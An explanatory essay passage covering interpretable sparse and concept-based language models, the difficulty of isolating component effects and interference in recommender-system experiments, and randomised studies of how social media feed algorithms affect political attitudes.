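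In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make these quantities easier to find by removing most of a network's connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit could then exchange information with only a few others, which discourages the network from spreading one concept across many units.

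The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects the opening mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. Ablating the small circuits severely damaged performance on their tasks, so the rest of the network could not make up for their loss.

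The best evidence that Gao and colleagues understood a circuit is that they used it to predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore expected the model to treat long nested lists as if they were not nested, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

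These sparse models are small, and they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they expect that sparse models will never match the most capable models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a later project, trained a model with only five layers on simple children's stories.

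Readable circuits for a few tasks also leave most of the network unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model describe those places. A description passed if restoring the weight only in the places described recovered at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The descriptions cover when a weight matters but don't explain what it contributes.

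Making an existing model sparse would take less compute than training a sparse one from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) takes this approach with attention, but on two tasks only 40–50% of the most important attention heads in GPT-2 were also among the most important in its sparse version. The sparse model may be easier to read, but its circuits are an unreliable guide to the original's.

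### Steerling-8B

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a much larger model by making only its last step readable. The model, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Software first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" or "sarcasm". The model learned to predict these labels, along with a larger set of "unknown" concepts that have no labels.

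Just before the output, the model replaces its internal state with a sum of concepts and a residual, the part that the concepts don't capture. The last step is linear, so the score of each possible next token splits exactly:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

For example, a score of 9 for the word "goal" might consist of 5 from "football", 1 from "business planning", 2 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual. The final version uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at a time.

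The base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Madsen and colleagues describe it as within about 10% of these models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The version trained to follow instructions averaged 33.6%, about a quarter below the mean of the five models they compared it with.

Such comparisons can't separate the performance lost to readability from the effects of less computation and different data. So the researchers also trained smaller models with and without the concept step, and found that the loss from adding it did not grow with scale. But they kept the residual, which leaves this step only partly readable, because removing it made the model considerably less capable.

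After the main training, known and unknown concepts together accounted for about 88% of the size of the contributions to the output, but this figure doesn't show how much came from named concepts. The names can also be misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The label would then be incomplete, even though the arithmetic would be correct.

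The result resembles a linear regression whose inputs come from a deep network. A user can see exactly how much "football" added to the score for "goal", but the layers that identified the text as being about football are those of an ordinary transformer. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the entire model. To learn why a concept became active, an investigator would still have to intervene in those earlier layers.

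## Why one component's effect is hard to isolate in a large algorithmic system

Even if every model in a large system were as easy to interpret as a linear regression, reading them one at a time would not show what each contributes to the result. Recommender systems, for example, which choose the videos, posts or products people see online, pass each item through several models in turn, and each model's effect depends on the others.

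### The path of one video

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the system behind one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. When a viewer opens the app, the selector narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. The ranker then predicts how long the viewer would watch each candidate and how likely they are to like or share it. It combines these predictions into a score, using weights that reflect the platform's business goals, and the platform sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the viewer's phone. The models later learn from whether the viewer watches or swipes away.

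Other systems have more stages. *TGR* (2026) describes a Tencent media platform where pre-ranking, fine-ranking, blending, filtering and business rules all come after the selector.

Suppose the score is the predicted viewing time in seconds plus 20 times the probability of a like. With a prediction of 12 seconds and a 5% chance of a like, the bicycle video gets 13 points. The formula is a linear model with two coefficients, so anyone can see what would raise the score. But whether 13 points is enough depends on which other videos the selector let through. If the selector left out the bicycle video, its score would make no difference. The predictions also depend on which viewers saw similar videos under earlier versions of the system.

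### Two improvements that make things worse

Suppose a company has a new selector and a new ranker, and tests all four combinations of the old and new versions on large random groups of viewers. The table gives clicks per 1,000 videos shown.

| | Old ranker | New ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Old selector | 100 | 110 |
| New selector | 108 | 95 |

The new ranker adds 10 clicks with the old selector but reduces clicks by 13 with the new selector, so it has no single effect. If the separate gains from the new ranker and the new selector added up, the system with both would get 118 clicks. It gets 95, and the shortfall of 23 is the interaction between the two components.

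This could happen if the new ranker relies heavily on each video's past clicks, while the new selector lets in many recent uploads that have none. Each team might test its own component alongside the old version of the other, correctly report a gain, and be surprised by the result when the company launches both.

Averaging over the order of the changes doesn't solve the problem. The Shapley value would divide the overall loss of 5 clicks into −1.5 for the ranker and −3.5 for the selector. These numbers add up to the total, but they don't show that either component would be an improvement by itself.

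*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, summarizes this kind of problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a model changes, retraining may change the weights of all the others. Changing the settings or training data may also do this. Even correcting a mistake can do harm. Suppose a click model always predicts twice the true probability, and the ranker has learned to give its predictions half the weight it would give accurate ones. If another team fixes the click model, the ranker will give clicks too little weight until someone retrains it.

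Some changes affect nothing else, so the maxim is too strong if taken literally. But *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) shows that the interactions can be large. In its experiments, several simple selectors each propose one item, and a ranker picks one of the proposals. About 10% of the items are good. If ten selectors choose at random from separate pools, there is a 65% chance that at least one proposal is good, so a perfect ranker would raise the chance of a good recommendation from 10% to 65%. With only one selector, the same ranker would change nothing, because there would be only one proposal to pick from.

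The experiments used simple linear models on artificial data and Amazon product reviews, not a live platform. But Hron and colleagues also prove that selectors trained independently can do no better than random choice. An earlier paper, *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020), found that a method of trying out unfamiliar items that is nearly optimal in a one-stage system can fail in a two-stage one, where its losses may keep growing in proportion to time.

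Companies usually deal with interactions by testing a change to one stage while keeping the others fixed. *PAIR* (2026) reports that a new selector at LinkedIn raised the click rate by 7.5% when both groups used the same ranker. The improvement was smaller than in offline tests of the selector, because its proposals still had to pass through the ranker and other product rules. This is a sound estimate of the selector's effect with that ranker, but the effect might be quite different with another one.

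Some platforms are now merging the stages. In *OneTrans-V2* (2026), one model replaces three, and sales per user rose by 9.74% in a randomised test. But the new model also does more computation per request, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from merging. *OneRanker* (2026) reports a similar test in Weixin's advertising system, with the last stage unchanged, and attributes the results to merging two stages. Strictly, the test measures the effect of replacing the two old stages with this particular new model.

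### Ignoring information that the system has used

A recommender system's records shouldn't omit a confounder, as a bank's might, because the system's own software makes the choices and can record everything they depend on. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that companies nevertheless create confounding by ignoring information they have.

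Suppose a platform has two videos to recommend, and half its viewers are keen users.

| Viewers | Click on the film trailer | Click on the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Keen | 60% | 50% |
| Casual | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 35% | 40% |

If a system can tell the two groups apart, it should show the trailer to keen viewers and the recipe to casual ones, which gives an average click rate of 45%. Otherwise, it should show everyone the recipe.

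Suppose the platform has been choosing what to show based on whether each viewer is keen, with a few random choices mixed in, but decides that this costs too much. Its engineers train a new click model on yesterday's log and leave out whether each viewer is keen. In that log, the trailer has a click rate of about 60% and the recipe about 30%, because most of the people who saw the trailer were keen. Using the new model, the platform therefore shows everyone the trailer, and the click rate falls to 35%.

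Merkov and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo simulated a similar sequence with ten possible recommendations and 400,000 samples. The click rate fell on the day after the switch and recovered the next day, because by then the log came from a system that no longer used the omitted information.

The problem lasted longer in a simulated A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a system. One version used the extra information and the other didn't, but both learned from a combined log. The simpler version remained confounded for as long as the test ran. Training each version only on its own users' data fixed this but left each with a smaller sample.

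Splitting a system into modules can also cause confounding. Suppose one team predicts whether a viewer will click on an advert, another predicts whether a click will lead to a sale, and the system multiplies the two probabilities to choose the advert. If the teams use different information about the viewer, each model leaves out something that influenced which adverts people saw, so both models could be confounded even if each team follows good practice.

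Merkov and colleagues argue this last case from a causal diagram, without a simulation, and they don't measure how much confounding harms any live platform. They propose fitting one model to all the relevant information before simplifying the rule for choosing. That works against the main reason for having modules, which is to let teams work separately.

### Groups that affect each other

Randomly assigning viewers to two versions of a system prevents their characteristics from confounding the comparison. But the groups can still influence each other, which statisticians call interference.

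A component's effect can be hard to isolate when the versions being compared share training data. Suppose a new selector shows each viewer a few untested videos, and its only benefit is that the system learns which of them are good. Viewers would click 110 times per 1,000 videos if everyone had the new selector, and 100 times if everyone had the old one. In an A/B test with equal groups, both versions learn from the same data, but only half the viewers are shown the untested videos, so both versions might get 105 clicks. The test would then show no effect, even though launching the new selector for everyone would add 10 clicks per 1,000 videos.

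Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. In their simulations of 100 users and 1,000 items, ordinary A/B tests were usually biased. In the worst cases, a test exaggerated almost tenfold how often people took up an algorithm's recommendations, because the algorithm benefited from its competitor's exploration.

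Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the bias in a real test that boosted recently published content in randomly chosen countries. In countries without the boost, engagement with recent content rose more where people's viewing overlapped more with that of the boosted countries. In the boosted countries, overlap made almost no difference. This fits the idea that data from the boosted countries influenced recommendations elsewhere, but they acknowledge that it isn't rigorous proof, because overlap was not randomised.

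The groups in a test can also compete with each other. Suppose each half of a platform's creators gets 50 views, and the platform then boosts one half. If the boost moves 10 views from the other half, the test shows 60 views against 40, a 50% advantage. Boosting every creator would change nothing, because the total would still be 100 views. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on shared budgets in which the bias from competition reached 230% of the effect.

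### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

A recommender that learns from its users also influences its future training data. Sculley and colleagues add that two systems can affect each other without exchanging any data. For example, if one model chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, improving the first may change how people click on the reviews, and the second model then learns from those clicks.

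Luo and colleagues studied a case where such learning may have undermined a well-meant campaign. The Chinese video platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user after one reminder. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the control group.

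The reminders reached 18.5% of the treated users and 2.3% of the controls. During the campaign, the treated group spent 14.75% *more* time in the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. The difference in total use was around 0.8% to 1.0% for the next six weeks and then faded, but the difference in night use was still 3.6% in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues estimate a 93% rise in night use among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign. The baseline for that percentage is an average across users of all kinds, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign. The people who saw a reminder were night users, so the rise relative to their own usual night use was presumably smaller.

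Because the platform chose the treated users at random, this is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but the reason is less certain. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system had been showing some people too few celebrity videos for them to discover that they liked them. In their account, the reminders revealed this taste, and the recommender then changed what it showed these users. Viewers' enjoyment of the videos could explain the initial rise, and retraining would explain why it lasted.

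Several findings support this account. After the campaign, the treated users' feeds contained a larger share of games and anime and a smaller share of books. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds generally gained more. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranking system didn't control, stayed the same.

But a personalised feed also changes when its viewer's habits change. If the campaign got people into the habit of staying up late for some other reason, the recommender might then have shown them more of what late-night viewers watch. Oddly, the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, while the share of games rose by 3.9%. The increase in celebrity recommendations during the campaign looked largest among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of them, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups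 were not statistically significant.

The platform could have tested the explanation by keeping some treated users' responses to the reminders, and their later viewing, out of the recommender's training data. It would have chosen half of the treated users at random for this. If night use had stayed high only among the other half, retraining would have been the likely cause.

### Randomising several components, and waiting

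An experiment like that is a factorial test, which randomises two or more things independently and measures every combination. The table of selectors and rankers came from one. A factorial test is the most direct way to detect an interaction, but measuring the interaction between two components as precisely as an ordinary test measures one change takes four times as many viewers. Ten components with two versions each have 1,024 combinations, and some may make no sense or be too unpleasant to try on real users.

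A factorial test also doesn't prevent interference. If all four groups contribute to the same training data, the new selector may affect viewers who still have the old one.

A two-week test would have missed most of the aftermath of the sleep campaign. To detect such slow effects, a company can launch a change but keep the old version for a small holdout group. The Tencent project tested a new selection method on 6% of traffic for two weeks, then launched it and kept a long-term holdout.

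A long holdout is hard to interpret because the rest of the system keeps changing. Suppose the company in the earlier example launches its new ranker and keeps the old one for a holdout group. At first the new ranker is ahead by 10 clicks. If another team then gives everyone the new selector, the new ranker falls 13 clicks behind, although nobody has changed it. Both measurements are correct, but the first compares the rankers under the old selector and the second compares them under the new one. The holdout group may also benefit from data that the new version collects, unless the company trains its models separately.

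### Keeping the groups apart

Brennan and colleagues compared three ways of separating the groups to reduce interference. A platform can randomise clusters of similar users, such as countries. It can let each algorithm learn only from its own users. Or it can split both the users and the catalogue in half, so that each half of the users sees only one half of the items.

In their simulations, all three reduced the bias. Dividing both users and items worked best in the main comparison, and randomising clusters worked least well. But separating the training data gives each algorithm less data to learn from, and dividing the catalogue also gives it fewer items to recommend. If this affects one algorithm more than the other, the test has a new bias. Cluster randomisation avoids that problem, but its estimates are less precise. It also works only if the clusters have little influence on one another.

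Shen and colleagues measured the effect of separation at Snap by giving every test group the same recommendation policy. When each compared group had 10% of viewers, cutting the available creators from 70% to 10% reduced time spent on new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and creators, the reduction was 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but companies often run these tests to learn about new content.

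It might seem that a large enough platform could avoid this cost, since 10% of an enormous catalogue is still enormous. Shen and colleagues show that this depends on how common outstanding matches are. They model a viewer's experience by the best match among the available items. If match quality follows an exponential distribution, keeping a tenth of a million candidates lowers the expected quality of the best match by 16%, and keeping a tenth of a billion lowers it by 11%. But if the probability of a match better than x falls in proportion to x raised to the power −α, the loss for a large catalogue is approximately

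loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where p is the fraction of the catalogue that remains. With p = 0.1 and α = 10, the loss is 21% however large the catalogue is.

Both groups in such a test lose the same share of the catalogue, so comparing them can still be fair. But *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) points out that a result from two small markets may not apply to one large market. Platforms also run hundreds of experiments at once, and giving each one its own isolated market would make the markets very small.

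Some compromises require fewer resources. A platform can randomise only viewers or only creators, and *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) finds that platforms should generally randomise the smaller side, which reduces the bias without making the estimates much noisier. A platform can also alternate everyone between the two versions so that the groups never compete, but what the models learn during one period can carry over into the next.

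### Recording what viewers could have seen

Many recommenders already choose items partly at random. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) shows how to use this randomness to measure the effects of different kinds of content without a separate experiment. Each time the system shows an item, it also has to log at least one item it could have shown instead, and the ratio of their probabilities of being shown.

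Suppose a platform wants to know whether celebrity videos get more clicks. For each viewer, the system picks two videos and tosses a fair coin to decide which to show.

| Viewers | Two celebrity videos | One of each | Two ordinary videos | Click rate, whatever they see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heavy users | 80 | 20 | 0 | 60% |
| 100 light users | 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% |

In this example, celebrity videos have no effect on anyone. But 90 of the 100 people who see one are heavy users, so celebrity videos get a click rate of 56%, against 24% for ordinary videos. The log of alternatives can be used to correct for this difference in audience. Among the 40 viewers whose alternatives were one video of each kind, the coin assigns each kind to 10 heavy users and 10 light users on average, so both kinds get a click rate of 40%.

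In general, for these mixed pairs,

effect = average outcome when the celebrity video was shown − average outcome when the ordinary video was shown

The analyst doesn't need to know who is a heavy user, or even that heavy use matters. If the coin is biased, the analyst weights each viewer by one divided by the probability of seeing what they saw.

The method works only if the system chooses randomly within each pair. Logging the second-best video doesn't help if the system always shows the best one. If the system didn't record the probabilities, an analyst can estimate them by running the same algorithm repeatedly for the same viewer. That may be practical for a language model whose provider keeps old versions available, but many recommenders change too often.

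Even then, if celebrity videos also tend to be shorter, the estimate includes the effect of their length as well as the effect of the celebrity. It therefore does not measure the effect of adding a celebrity to an otherwise identical video. Athey and colleagues argue that this combined effect is what a platform needs to know when deciding whether to show more of its existing celebrity videos. The estimate covers only viewers who could have seen either kind of video, here 40 out of 200.

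The method also assumes that a viewer's response depends only on what that viewer saw. In the sleep campaign, this kind of log could have helped measure how people responded to a reminder that night, but it would not by itself have shown how their responses changed the recommendations in the following weeks.

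## What experiments on social media feeds could and could not show

The sleep campaign changed a feed to alter what people watched and for how long. Public arguments about feeds are more often about politics, especially whether ranking algorithms make people more hostile to the other side. Political scientists call this hostility affective polarisation, and often measure it by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 to 100.

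Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different feeds to test how the feeds affect them. The most common alternative to an algorithmic feed is a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. The experiments compared different feeds, at different times, among people with different histories, which may explain why their findings about what "the algorithm" does to people seem to conflict.

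### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users from the default feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. The journalist Mathew Ingram puts the sample at more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram.

The people who were moved spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of content from untrustworthy sources in their Facebook feeds rose by more than two-thirds, while their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and content from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences made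 up the difference.

Yet Guess and colleagues detected no significant change in affective polarisation, in disagreement over issues, in political knowledge or in other key attitudes.

This result includes all the effects of the move, including how people used the time they saved. Iyer reports that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own algorithms. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if someone read as many Facebook posts as before, but in a different order.

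### The 63 emergency changes

Meta, which owns both platforms, altered the comparison feed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Using separate data from Meta, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24%.

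Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may have caused a considerable part of this gap, so readers could wrongly credit Facebook's ordinary algorithm with filtering out misinformation.

A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes might have affected the result. Suppose the algorithmic feed had 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 on the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. The algorithmic feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by 22% instead of 41%.

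The true correction could be quite different. The experiment began almost six weeks before the election, so the changes can have affected only part of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. And the 24% comes from comparing Facebook before and after the election, when the news was also changing. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in election misinformation might have hidden part of the drop. Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the changes, so outsiders can't determine the true correction.

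Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original authors stood by their overall conclusions. They said their results compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and that readers should not extend them to algorithms used outside the study period. They also noted that their paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about them.

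Bagchi and colleagues are right that the changes affect the study's validity, but only in the sense that they affect which algorithm the comparison is about. The comparison between the two groups is still sound, because both lived through the same election and chance decided who got which feed. The result is an average over at least two versions of Facebook's ranking, one of them designed for an emergency, which few readers of the original abstract would have guessed.

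The dispute also does not change the finding on attitudes. The emergency changes may have made the algorithmic feed less polarising than usual, which would have hidden a benefit of the chronological feed. But nobody measured attitudes under the ordinary algorithm in the same weeks.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who were already used to it. An experiment on X could also study the effect of adding the algorithm, because X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed.

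For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active US users in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. At the start, 3,759 of these (76%) used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 1,206 (24%) used the chronological one. The researchers assigned everyone at random to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Comparing the assigned feeds within each starting group gives the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who began on the chronological feed, and of switching it off for people who began on the algorithmic one.

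| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (95% confidence interval) | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
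| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

All figures are in percentage points, and none in the last column is statistically significant. Several intervals in the middle column come close to zero, so the direction of the effects is better established than their size.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, and the reported P value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. A reversal of 0.12 is well outside that range, so the lack of an effect from switching off is not just a result of having too few participants.

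Neither change had a detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation (people's feelings about the other party). The estimates were −0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off. People's views on Ukraine and Trump did shift. This shift seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

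Some participants did not keep to their assigned feed. A browser extension that some participants installed showed that 89.15% of them were using the feed they had been assigned, and 85.38% of the full sample said they had complied always or most of the time. The main estimates are based on the feed people were assigned, whether or not they used it, because people who complied may differ from those who didn't. Separate estimates for people who said they had complied were very similar.

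### Why switching off did not undo the effect

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a language app to explain the general problem. If researchers asked long-time Duolingo users to stop for a week, their fluency would hardly change, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. This is an example of hysteresis, which means that a system's present state depends on its history as well as its present inputs.

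On X, part of that history is the list of accounts a person follows. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts they don't follow. Someone might come across an activist's account there, follow it, and keep seeing its posts after returning to the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues found evidence for the beginning of this process. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. It also contained 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts. Switching the algorithm on made people more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). Switching it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

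The browser extension could record both of a person's feeds, whichever one they were using. The researchers could therefore compare the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed with those of people who had never switched. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) in the first group. Since the algorithm does not choose the posts in a chronological feed, this difference must come from the accounts people followed. There was no such difference before the experiment. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, so the estimate is imprecise.

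The evidence for the rest of the process is weaker. Researchers randomly assigned who got the algorithm, but participants chose whether to follow activists. The newly followed accounts may have changed people's views, or posts in the algorithmic feed may have changed their views and led them to follow the accounts. Following is a mediator in the first case and a side effect in the second. Researchers could tell these apart by hiding posts from newly followed accounts for a random half of the participants.

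The experiment also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone. The two estimates come from different people, and those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they did not measure, such as a desire for control. An experiment that switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people would remove this doubt.

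The asymmetry nevertheless changes how one should read the Facebook result. Turning off the algorithm on X also had no detectable effect on attitudes, and anyone who ran only that half of the experiment would have concluded that the algorithm was politically harmless. Guess and colleagues ran only that half on Facebook and Instagram. Their result is compatible with an algorithm that never influenced anyone's politics, or with one that did so years earlier. The X experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because X is a different platform with a different owner.

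### Changing particular posts

Switching between two complete feeds changes many things at once, including the amount of news, entertainment and hostility. Researchers who want to measure the effect of one kind of post can re-rank the feed themselves. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that experiments on platform features generally need the platform's collaboration, which is rarely available. A browser extension avoids the need for collaboration by rearranging posts after the platform has sent them.

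In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as polarising. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the week after, it moved polarising posts far down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. Each group had its own control group.

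People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point scale (0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). In this experiment, showing people fewer of the posts changed their attitudes within a week, so hysteresis is not a general rule about feeds. Some feelings may depend mostly on what people have read recently.

The two effects were similar in size, which is a little odd because the first group's exposure to polarising posts fell by 91% while the second group's rose by only 23%. The added posts agreed with the participant's own politics and came from other participants' feeds, so each may have had a stronger effect than a post the extension removed. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could be quite unequal.

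The experiment is good evidence about how these posts affect readers, but Piccardi and colleagues measured attitudes the day after it ended, so how long the effects last is unknown. It is weak evidence about how many of these posts X's algorithm adds. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the algorithm is probably amplifying them already, because it favours engaging posts and political posts get more engagement than others. But in their data, polarising political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones.

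*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique for up to six months on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people and five alternative rankings. One ranking raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another inserted news from credible sources. On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. Two of the rankings had statistically significant effects on polarisation individually, but this doesn't show that they worked better than the other three, since the differences between rankings may be due to chance.

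### One version, one time, one history

| Experiment | Feed before | Change | Period | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm | Chronological feed | Autumn 2020 | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological feed on X | X's algorithm | Summer 2023 | More conservative on issues, no change in polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm | Chronological feed | Summer 2023 | No detectable change |
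| Piccardi and colleagues | X's algorithm | Fewer or more polarising posts | Summer 2024 | Warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Each platform's default | Five alternative rankings | September 2024 to February 2025 | Slightly less polarised |

Each row gives the estimate for a different effect, so none of the results refutes another. Each estimate holds for the two feeds compared, as they were during the experiment, among people who had already used the platform for years.

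The feeds keep changing. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines three updates to Facebook's ranking, in 2016, 2018 and 2021. It estimates their effects by comparing what people saw with a statistical forecast of what they would have seen without the updates. The 2018 update, which gave less prominence to posts from Pages, had a large and lasting effect on the share of posts in people's feeds that were political, but barely changed the number of them. Even for a single update, whether the algorithm changed people's exposure to politics depends on whether exposure is measured by the number of political posts or by their share of the feed.

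### If everyone's feed changed

All the experiments in the table randomised individuals and left the rest of the platform unchanged. People on a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithm and shared. This kind of interference between groups also affects tests of recommenders.

The people who write posts respond to ranking too. Suppose a commentator has 100,000 followers. The algorithm shows an angry post to 10% of them and a calm one to 5%, while a chronological feed would show either to 6%. If researchers move 1,000 followers to the chronological feed, an angry post reaches 9,960 people and a calm one 5,010. The commentator therefore keeps writing angry posts, and the 1,000 people in the experiment keep reading them. If the platform moved everybody, both kinds of post would reach 6,000 people, and the commentator would no longer reach more people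 by being angry.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the Facebook experiment did not cover the possibility that ranking changes what people choose to post. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because people might then post differently. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, and the effect could also go the other way. For instance, a chronological feed rewards people for posting often, which might fill it with repetitive posts.

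A larger sample of individuals would not solve the problem. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare such experiments to testing whether high demand causes blackouts by raising demand at randomly chosen substations. If the researchers choose only a few, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails. If they choose many, the whole grid goes down, including the substations in the control group. In both cases the two groups have the same outcome, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that high demand doesn't cause blackouts.

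Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend studying units larger than individuals and combining experiments with observation and simulation. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) describe such a simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*. They fitted a model to Italian political debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, with separate parameters for what people see and whether they retweet it. Then they gave every simulated user a chronological feed.

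The study measured segregation by how far politicians and news outlets fall into clusters whose members share followers with one another but not with outsiders. Segregation fell in every simulated run, and still fell in 86% of runs when only a tenth of users got the chronological feed. An experiment on individuals can't measure this outcome because segregation is a property of the whole network.

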